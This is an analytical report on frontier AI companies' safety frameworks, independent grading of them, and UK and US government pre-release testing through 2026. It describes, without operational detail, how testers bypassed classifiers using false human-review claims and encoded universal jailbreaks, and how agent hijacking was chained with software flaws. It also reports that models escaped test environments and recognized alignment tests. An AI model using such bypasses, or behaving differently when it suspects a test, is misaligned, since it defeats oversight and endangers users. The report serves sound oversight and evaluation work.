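A safety framework is more specific than the White House pledge because a company names the dangerous abilities it will test for and commits in advance to a response. Companies have generally carried out the parts they could afford, but several rewrote requirements that looked likely to become very expensive.

### How a framework works

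Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and other developers soon wrote similar documents. In a post on the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) describes the original as a set of if-then commitments.

The "if" is a *capability threshold*, such as the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological weapon. The company tests whether a model has reached it. The "then" is a set of required safeguards. At the level Anthropic calls ASL-3, these include stronger protection against theft of the model's weights, and *classifiers*, programs that read users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous ones.

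A framework also needs a rule for what to do if a model reaches the threshold before the safeguards are ready. Anthropic originally said its framework "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models in that case, according to PC Gamer.

The tests leave a lot to the company's judgment, because a tester who doesn't try hard will underestimate what a model can do. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found several shortfalls, which it still lists on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques, such as giving the model several attempts and keeping the best one. In one area, the tests weren't designed to show that the model was as far below the threshold as the policy required.

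Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models much riskier. It also extended the interval between rounds of testing from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. That may be true, but the company still missed a deadline and then gave itself more time. Outsiders would probably never have learned about the missing techniques if Anthropic hadn't disclosed them.

### Who published a framework after the Seoul summit

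In May 2024, 16 companies signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which opened in Paris on February 10, 2025. The framework had to define the level at which a severe risk would be intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the model's risks below that level. Four more companies signed later.

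METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* tracks what the signatories published. By December 2025 the count was:

| | Original 16 signatories | 4 later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | 10 | 2 (Magic, Nvidia) |
| Published something narrower | 2 (IBM, Samsung) | 0 |
| Published nothing | 4 (Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu) | 2 (01.AI, Minimax) |

The ten were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. xAI had only a draft by the deadline. It promised a final version within three months but took until August 2025.

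Almost none of the other companies that missed the deadline had published a framework by December 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve published frameworks in March, a few weeks after the deadline, and the December edition still listed twelve.

A published framework may also fall short of the commitments. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, concluded nine days after the deadline that most of the 16 companies had not fulfilled every part of the promise, and it named Meta and xAI as well as Mistral. An online comment from the week of the deadline, *Two more disclaimers from both policies that worry me*, pointed to clauses that let a company abandon its policy if competitors were doing worse or if the policy hurt its business. The Seoul text contains no such exception.

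The Seoul pledge can't have caused Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind to write frameworks, because all three had published one before the summit. It is more likely to have caused the other seven to write theirs. Several of them published in the last days before the deadline, and it's hard to think of another reason for so many to choose the same week. The pledge probably did get some companies to write a document they would otherwise have written later or not at all, but the publication dates don't show whether they then ran more tests.

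### Late reports and hurried tests

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and within days anyone with a free account could use it. The company didn't publish a model card, its name for a system card, until April 16, and the first version was only six pages long. Google told *TechCrunch* that the release was experimental, that the company had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. That August, 60 British members of parliament accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and the company replied that it was keeping them.

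Google's defense depends on calling the model "experimental", a label that makes sense when only a few hundred testers can use a model. The public could already use this one, and the label would not have made a dangerous ability any less dangerous. Still, the late report doesn't show that Google ran the tests late.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on April 14, 2025, and never published a system card. The company told *TechCrunch* that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model and so didn't need one. This is a better excuse than Google's, since OpenAI already had more capable models on the market. But if a company decides which of its models count as frontier, it can also decide when its promises apply.

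The same month, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI's staff and outside testers now had only days to test new models for danger, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Automation could well explain part of the change, but some experiments, such as testing whether a model helps novices do better in a laboratory, can't be finished in a week. OpenAI's framework set no minimum testing time, so a hurried test would still have complied with it.

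Documents also can't show how a company treats its own staff's warnings. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

### When a threshold did trigger stronger safeguards

The best evidence that frameworks affect conduct comes from two releases in mid-2025. On May 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, which it had never used before. It hadn't established that the model could help a novice make a weapon, but it could no longer rule that out, so it treated the model as if it had reached the threshold. On July 17, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the system as High in biology and added safeguards, while saying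 it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. The extra protection for GPT-6 Astra in 2026 followed the same logic at a higher level.

Anthropic credits the policy with making it develop better classifiers. The company has an interest in saying so, but dated documents lend the claim some support. In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding plan for four layers of protection, seven months before it launched the model that needed them. The layers were limits on who could use the model with adjusted safeguards, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring afterward, and a procedure for fixing jailbreaks.

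Self-interest also doesn't explain the classifiers well. They cost money to run, sometimes block legitimate scientists, and mainly protect people outside the company. Anthropic would probably have built some defenses anyway because biological weapons were getting so much attention, but the framework gave its staff a deadline that depended on the model's abilities.

The same episode shows how a company can change its standard instead of its conduct. On May 14, eight days before the launch, Anthropic amended a footnote about which thieves its ASL-3 security had to stop. The footnote had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and the amendment extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic calls this a minor revision, and perhaps few companies could stop such a person. But the published text doesn't show whether Anthropic would have met the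 old standard at launch.

### What independent graders found

The best-known grading of AI companies' safety practices is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that organized a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. The index, published in July, covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas. The institute collected public documents and survey answers up to June 3, 2026. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged their grades.

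Anthropic ranked first in the 2026 AI Safety Index with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) lists scores of 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind. The order of the companies is more informative than the letter grades, because a B− starts at 2.7 and a C+ at 2.3, so Anthropic and OpenAI each missed a higher grade by a few hundredths of a point.

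The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest grade for safety frameworks, a B−. No other company got more than a C+, and two got an F. The reviewers thought that frameworks had become fuller but were still weak in practice, with thresholds that lacked numbers, audits that weren't really independent, and uncertainty about who could stop a release. At OpenAI, leadership can overrule the Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, it isn't clear which body, if any, could halt a deployment against the executives' wishes. xAI has no procedure that connects reaching a threshold to a decision about release.

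These grades measure the quality of a company's policies and practices, and only partly whether it does what it promised. The institute advises four companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu) to publish a full framework, but only two companies failed in that area, so at least two passed without having published one. The institute says the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation. Counting regulation is a sensible way to judge how safely a company is likely to act, but it does little to measure whether the company keeps its promises. The experts also set their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how much they disagreed.

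The index's most important finding here is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger line. OpenAI was early to do so, and since April 2025 its framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change and judges that overall risk won't meaningfully rise.

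### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, no longer promised to keep that commitment regardless of what competitors did.

Anthropic gives three reasons. The first is that it was hard to tell whether a model had reached a threshold. By 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials would be better evidence, but they took so long that newer models had come out by the time they finished. Anthropic had the same trouble with its threshold for automating AI research. Two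 weeks before the rewrite, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached that threshold, but warned that the assessments were becoming more subjective than it would like.

The second reason is political. Anthropic had hoped governments would respond as models crossed thresholds, but the American government had become more interested in competitiveness. The third is that some future safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone. A report from RAND, a research organization, describes security that could withstand attacks by the most capable states as "currently not possible".

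Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that if a careful developer paused while others went on, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. This is a serious argument, and the same problem makes delay so damaging for a company acting alone. But Anthropic concedes in the same passage that the situation hadn't yet arisen, so it dropped the promise before anyone could see whether it would keep it.

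The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still promises to delay in some situations, but only for what it calls highly capable models, meaning roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress:

| Situation | Does Anthropic promise to delay? |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Yes, until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
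| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Yes, until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards | No |
| It can't tell what competitors are doing | No |

The promise therefore applies when Anthropic is far enough ahead that a delay would hurt it little, or when its competitors have accepted similar burdens. If neither is true, which is the situation that worries people most about a race, Anthropic has no duty to wait. Anthropic itself decides which situation it is in, and it expects that it often won't have enough information to be sure.

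Another provision covers cases where the total risk from AI is high but Anthropic thinks its own models add little to it. Anthropic may go ahead, but it must publish its reasoning and get approval from both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the Future of Life Institute's panel, says companies now plan to release systems even if doing so is demonstrably unsafe. That description is harsh, but this provision does allow a release that the old policy would have forbidden.

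In exchange, Anthropic promised to disclose more. It now has to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a "roadmap" of safety goals that it calls public targets rather than hard commitments. By April it had met two of the goals, launching some ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. Both are useful, but starting a project and writing a report are among the easier goals to meet.

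A report requires outside review only if it covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, and none of Anthropic's models met that condition in February. An outside party also checks each year whether the company followed its own procedures. Like the audits under Responsible Care, this check doesn't assess results.

In remarks quoted by Semafor, an Anthropic executive defended the change by asking what sense unilateral commitments made if competitors were "blazing ahead". The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word, and that some had stopped believing in any developer's safety commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* weighs the danger that other companies will follow Anthropic in weakening their commitments against the value of being honest about promises a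 company wouldn't keep.

Anthropic didn't literally break the policy, because the policy had always allowed changes and the company followed its procedure for making them. But people who had relied on the promise to pause, including some employees and supporters, had reason to feel that the promise mattered more than the procedure.

### A pause that no rule required

Nine months later, Anthropic paused anyway. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Anthropic had decided that the next generation needed better alignment and security than were in place at the time, so it moved the start from November to January.

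The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers against misuse improved, and it limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). It will try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making models more capable.

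Amodei calls the six-week pretraining delay very substantial because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that it postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. Lifland (2026) explains in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the effect is small because Anthropic's research continued during the delay, and adds that the estimate is probably slightly too low.

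Both claims can be true. A company can lose six weeks of sales from its next model while the field loses almost no time, because researchers keep finding better methods that they can apply once training starts. The forecast also doesn't measure what Anthropic said the delay was for. If the company uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if it doesn't slow the arrival of dangerous models.

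The 14-day wait might matter more. Lifland expects that if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their estimate isn't an independent check on Lifland's.

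Anthropic's reasons for pausing are unclear. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). But models from several companies, including Anthropic's, had escaped from test environments over the summer, and public pressure had grown. The Democrats had just won the House and had promised to make AI regulation a priority. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also asks for compulsory testing and a government power to block dangerous models, and presents the company's measures as first steps toward following the law he proposes. DuPont's offer to give up CFCs similarly showed regulators that a phase-out was possible.

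OpenAI also wasn't acting on a promise when it paused training after the Hugging Face break-in. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that the industry needed predictable pacing that outsiders could verify. He also said that companies still seemed to lack serious preventive controls.

### Can a promise bind a company that is free to rewrite it?

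A promise can still influence a company's behavior even if the company can revise it, because employees object to public revisions, journalists write about them, and competitors use them in recruiting. Amodei claims that the recruiting pressure is strong. He asks new staff who chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to mention that practice to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in it.

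The earlier payoff model can show how far this goes. Suppose that secretly breaking a promise costs a company 80 on average, in millions of dollars (a 40% chance of losing 200), and that openly rewriting it costs 30. A safeguard that costs 10 is cheaper than either, so the company provides it. A pause that costs 60 is cheaper than getting caught, but more expensive than a rewrite, so the company rewrites the promise. In general, it keeps a promise with an extra cost of c only if

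c ≤ min(qL, R)

where qL is the expected cost of breaking the promise and R is the cost of revising it. If the promise were fixed, it would hold up to a cost of 80. Because the company can revise it, it holds only up to 30.

The numbers are invented, but Anthropic's record fits the pattern. It introduced the ASL-3 safeguards, which it says were manageable, and dropped the commitment that might have required it to stop while others continued. A framework like this can lead a company to build a safeguard earlier or better than it otherwise would, but it is much less likely to stop a release that the company's leaders badly want.

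How easily a company can change its framework depends partly on the procedure. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the trust. The company must publish the new version, with a record of what changed, no later than the day it takes effect. This makes it hard to change the policy quietly, but outsiders may get no advance warning. Frequent changes also make each one easier to miss. By July 8, 2026, when version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect, the company had issued five versions in less than five months.

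Some of those changes made the policy stricter. Since April the trust has been able to ask for an outside review of a risk report, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval for its choice of reviewer. Others are harder to classify. The threshold for AI research had referred to a model that could compress two years of progress into one. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, and Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities. That is probably harder to reach, since progress also depends on computing power, so the clarification may have delayed the strictest requirements. Anthropic doesn't regard the clarification as a significant change.

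California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, which may make some kinds of revisions to them harder. Anthropic's training delay isn't tied to any comparable document. Amodei has said the delay could last longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January, so the company will decide for itself whether it has made enough progress.

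## What has early government access changed in the models themselves?

Developers have fixed many flaws that British and American government testers found, most of them in the safeguards around a model. But none of the published accounts of those fixes describes a government finding delaying or stopping a release.

### From a summit promise to signed agreements

The British program started at a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said that companies including OpenAI and xAI had given Britain "privileged access" to their technology. He wanted the new AI Safety Institute, now UK AISI, to assess the next generation of models before their release in 2024. UKTN (2023), a technology news site, reported that it was unclear whether the plan was voluntary or binding. The opposition Labour Party promised to make such testing compulsory.

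The government also had to hire people who could do the work. According to UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024), the responsible department employed one AI researcher in June 2023, and the institute had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024. The report mentions one frontier model that the institute tested before deployment.

That same month, a committee of MPs raised concerns about press reports that some developers weren't giving the institute their unreleased models. It asked the government to list the models the institute had tested, the changes developers had made as a result, and any changes they had refused to make, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*. Those lists would have been strong evidence of whether the testing had an effect.

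Labour won the election that July, and its government replied to the committee in January 2025. It said that many details of the institute's work were too commercially sensitive to publish, the law firm Burges Salmon reported. It was also still negotiating access agreements with developers, according to Wiggin's *Governance of AI*, and planned to consult on binding rules. In October 2025 the junior technology minister, Narayan, still described the testing as voluntary in a written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*.

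The American agreements were more definite. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed memoranda that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to new models before and after their release (Campus Technology, *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2024). NIST said the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

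More agreements followed. In *Our 2025 year in review*, UK AISI's director, Beaumont (2025), lists memoranda between the British government and Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that include commitments to work with the institute, and describes a partnership with Google DeepMind on research and data sharing. When CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. NIST says the new American agreements allow testing in classified settings and let experts from other agencies take part.

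### One joint test, step by step

The two institutes' test of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an early example of this access. Anthropic released the model on October 22, 2024, and the technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) came out four weeks later. The report says that testers had a "limited period of access" but doesn't give the number of days.

The testers worked in four steps:

1. They ran practice tasks and read the results, looking for problems that made the model seem weaker than it was.
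2. They adjusted the instructions and the test environments to remove those problems.
3. They ran the full set of tests.
4. They reviewed the results, corrected a few remaining bugs and wrote up their findings.

In many of the tests, the model worked as an agent. The testers' software gave it a task and some tools. The model then proposed a command, and the software ran it in an isolated environment and returned the output. This exchange repeated until the model finished the task or ran out of steps.

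NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* summarizes the scores:

| Test | Tester | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% |
| Apprentice-level hacking tasks | UK | 36% | 29% |
| Improving other AI models | US | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% | 64% |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% | 35% |

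Some of these gaps are tiny. On the public hacking challenges, the difference between 32.5% and 35% is one challenge out of 40. In biology, the model did worse than human experts on most of the American institute's multiple-choice questions, but with the right software it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences. UK AISI didn't publish its biology results.

The worst results concerned safeguards. American testers tried publicly available jailbreaks, most of which worked. British testers used both public jailbreaks and their own, and could routinely get past the safeguards. Both institutes shared their findings with Anthropic before the release.

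Anthropic released the model anyway, and NIST's summary doesn't mention any change the company made in response. The decision was less reckless than it sounds, because other companies' models had the same weakness and Anthropic hadn't yet built a model that it thought needed its stronger safeguards. Anthropic also wasn't overriding a verdict from the institutes, whose report warns against treating the results as a sign of whether the model was safe to release.

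The institutes tested OpenAI's o1 in much the same way before its release that December. They had an early version that had trouble using tools and lacked some of the planned safeguards (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They worked around the faults, but warned that a version better at using tools might score higher. Even so, o1 solved 45% of the public hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best comparison model. Experts from the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency, whose help a company would find hard to arrange for itself, read records of o1's attempts and commented on how realistic the tasks were.

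### Flaws that developers fixed

The clearest evidence of an effect comes from two posts that Anthropic and OpenAI published on September 12, 2025.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how Anthropic gave both bodies early versions of the classifiers that protect models such as Claude Opus 4. The testers got past a classifier by falsely stating that a human had already reviewed the material, and Anthropic patched the flaw. They also found a universal jailbreak, which hid the harmful exchange in an encoding that the classifiers missed. In response, Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of attack.

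That restructuring is a substantial change, and Anthropic credits it to the testers' discovery. But the company says only that testers found flaws "both before and after deployment", so it isn't clear which flaws it fixed before customers got the models. Anthropic doesn't report any change to a release date.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar project on safeguards against biological weapons. UK AISI began attacking these safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The two teams met about once a week, and UK AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded by fixing product settings, changing how it enforced its usage rules, and retraining classifiers. Some of the reported flaws had let people put harmful material into the system, or get it out, without triggering moderation.

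By the end, UK AISI judged the safeguards substantially stronger. It could still find universal jailbreaks, but developing one set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they finished. OpenAI deliberately didn't tie this work to any one launch, and it doesn't mention delaying either release.

CAISI found a more urgent problem in ChatGPT agent that July. Two software flaws could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless. But it then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

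The link between the government's finding and the fix is very clear, but this wasn't pre-deployment testing. CAISI's early access to ChatGPT agent helped it understand the design, but it attacked the version OpenAI had already released, so customers were exposed to the flaws for a time.

A delay would have made most sense for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI reports in the model's system card that it then updated the safeguards several times. But the version it gave UK AISI to retest had a configuration problem, so the institute couldn't check whether the final safeguards worked.

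OpenAI released the model without that check. It had some evidence of its own that the final safeguards worked, since they blocked every serious jailbreak that its other outside testers had found and verified. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objected that the public had only OpenAI's word for this, and that the company had no obligation to listen to the institute. The original attack took six hours to find, so a retest would probably have taken days rather than months, but OpenAI apparently didn't think the institute's confirmation was worth that delay.

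UK AISI had a wider role in testing the next model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, includes UK AISI's tests of the model's safeguards, its alignment and how well people can monitor its reasoning. OpenAI says that the hacking safeguards on the largest GPT-5.6 model block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. The April jailbreak may have contributed to that increase, but the card's introduction describes a generally more cautious approach and doesn't attribute the increase to any one test.

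The UK government says that its testing helps companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions". It may well do so in private. Developers rarely announce a release date far in advance, so outsiders wouldn't notice if a company took an extra week to fix a flaw. Still, a company that postponed a launch because of a government test would have good reason to mention it in a post about how well the testing works.

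### Would the companies have found the flaws themselves?

Both companies had other testers. OpenAI's biological safeguards went through more than 5,000 hours of other testing, and Anthropic pays members of the public who find jailbreaks. Anthropic says these rewards bring in many varied reports, while specialist teams are better at finding subtle flaws. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT agent supports the point about specialists, since it required expertise in both ordinary hacking and AI, and OpenAI's own testing had missed it.

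Some of the flaws that government testers found might never have caused harm. OpenAI let UK AISI read the reasoning of its safety monitors and turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Real attackers have neither advantage, and OpenAI says some of the failures would have been much harder for them to find. Counting fixed flaws therefore overstates how much safer the product became.

The companies also wrote these accounts themselves and benefit from showing that voluntary cooperation works. NIST cites the two posts as descriptions of the "concrete security improvements" that came from CAISI's work, so its statement adds little independent support. But the posts describe specific and sometimes embarrassing flaws in the companies' own products, which makes them more credible than general praise would be.

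In its 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says it found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. Its experts needed 10 minutes to break the biological safeguards on one leading system and more than seven hours to break those on another released six months later. The institute attributes such progress to extra layers of protection and to more work on finding and fixing jailbreaks, which was the purpose of the joint projects.

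But these were two different systems, and biology is one of the most heavily defended areas. Other recent systems could be broken with basic jailbreaks that anyone could find. The institute says that how hard a system is to break usually depends on how much effort the company puts into its defenses. More capable models weren't noticeably harder to break. Government testing therefore seems to help most where a developer already wants strong safeguards, with little sign that it makes a reluctant developer build them.

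### What testers can miss

Short access periods make models look weaker than they are. In one experiment, UK AISI spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions it gave a model for hacking tasks, and the model's success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points. A tester with only three days of access wouldn't have time for that work. Limited computing budgets also make models look weaker. GPT-5.5's scores on UK AISI's hacking tests kept rising as it was allowed to use more tokens (short pieces of text), up to the institute's limits of 50 million per attempt for individual tasks and 100 million for simulated network attacks, so its true ability was probably higher than its scores.

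Testers also need a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, to measure what it can do, and one with the exact safeguards that customers will get, to measure how well it is protected. The o1 test didn't include the full safeguards, and the problem with GPT-5.5 spoiled the retest. Testers may also lose time if they can't see how the safeguards work, so Anthropic gave government testers its classifiers' scores and a list of known weaknesses. Under a voluntary agreement, a less cooperative developer could withhold such information, including its monitors' reasoning.

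Test results can quickly go out of date. In May 2026, a month after the initial launch of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, UK AISI tested a newer version of the model. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer version completed a simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had managed before. Someone relying on the earlier test would have underestimated the newer version, which had the same name.

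Models increasingly recognize tests, which is a problem for both government and private testers. When Apollo Research, a private group, tested GPT-5.5, the model's reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected a test of its alignment in 22.1% of samples, up from 17.3% for GPT-5.4 and 11.7% for GPT-5.3 Codex. The figure was 52% in one test of whether it would deliberately underperform. GPT-5.5 didn't underperform, but a model that recognizes a test might behave differently with customers.

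The public can't easily tell how much these problems matter, because the institutes keep many of their results private. NIST's announcement in May 2026 gave the number of CAISI's evaluations, but not which models they covered or how developers responded to the findings. Some secrecy is necessary, since a detailed account of a jailbreak would help criminals. But the institutes could say whether a developer had fixed a flaw before release without explaining how to exploit it.

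### Helping developers or judging their models?

Both companies argue that continuing collaboration is more useful than a single test before launch, and the record so far supports them. The 2024 Sonnet test produced a long report but no documented change, while a few months of regular meetings in 2025 produced a series of fixes. Testers who stay involved get to know a system and can check whether a fix works. Government expertise has also helped produce a safeguard without a launch test. Anthropic worked with the US nuclear security agency on a classifier for nuclear misuse, which it now uses on conversations with Claude.

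But this comparison is somewhat unfair to one-off tests, because by mid-2025 both companies were releasing models that their own safety frameworks treated as possibly dangerous in biology, which gave them more reason to fix flaws than Anthropic had in 2024. Companies also have a reason to prefer a tester who helps them over one who might tell them not to release a model. Collaboration can make safeguards much better without anyone outside the company judging whether they are good enough. UK AISI says its safeguards work is meant to inform governments and help developers improve their security, and neither purpose requires such a judgment.

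A tester that depends on a developer's goodwill may also hesitate to criticize it. Anthropic did not give UK AISI access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says that comparable American organizations did get the model and that Anthropic gave no public explanation. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that British officials feared only the US government would end up reviewing frontier models. Nothing suggests that Anthropic was punishing the institute for an unwelcome finding, but any tester would notice that a developer can withdraw access without giving a reason.

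No published test result shows an institute toning down a technical finding to keep its access, though outsiders would find that hard to detect. The GPT-5.5 result was blunt, and OpenAI published it. The institutes' dependence on developers' goodwill probably affects what they tell the public more than it affects their technical findings. For example, UK AISI's trends report says that some recent systems are vulnerable to basic jailbreaks but doesn't name the systems. Their developers therefore face little pressure from customers to improve, even if the institute has been frank with them in private.

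## How voluntary is the 2026 US testing program, and who has taken part?

The testing program that President Trump ordered in June 2026 is formally voluntary, but OpenAI restricted a major release that same month at the government's request, two weeks after the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Officials have since written rules for the program but kept them secret, so the public knows less about how companies behave under the rules than about what happened before they existed.

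### What the June order provides for

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Trump signed on June 2, is mainly about cybersecurity, and its testing program covers only hacking. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. They also had to set the level at which a model becomes a *covered frontier model*. The NSA director decides which models qualify after consulting CISA and White House officials. Developers see the government's assessments only "as appropriate", so a company might not know how close its model is to that level.

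The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners". The developer can also help choose these partners, who get early access partly to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

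Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that allowed three would still be following the order. The period also ends when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. A draft of the order in May reportedly set the limit at 90 days, while AI companies pushed for about 14. The final figure is closer to what the companies wanted. Still, a developer that allowed the full 30 days would give testers more time than they have usually had.

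The last clause of Section 3 provides that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause limits only what officials can do under Section 3, so it is narrower than a ban on licensing. Section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws, including the Commerce Department's power to control exports. It also prevents anyone from using the order as the basis for a lawsuit, so a developer couldn't rely on it in court if the government kept a model too long or leaked confidential information.

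The order applies to individual models. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy nonprofit, had recommended reviewing developers instead, arguing in its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) that a system's abilities also depend on the software around the model and the computing power it gets. A model that falls below the threshold in June could therefore cross it in August with better tools, and the order has no rule for testing it again.

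### Two releases in June

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used its separate power over exports to restrict Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had just released. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

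*US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models* (Asokan, 2026) reports that the department had worried the models were too easy to jailbreak. In his letter lifting the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick credited Anthropic with taking steps to address the risks in coordination with the government. The controls were a legal order, so Anthropic's compliance is not evidence of whether voluntary programs work. But the controls showed other developers that the government could restrict exports of a model it considered unsafe.

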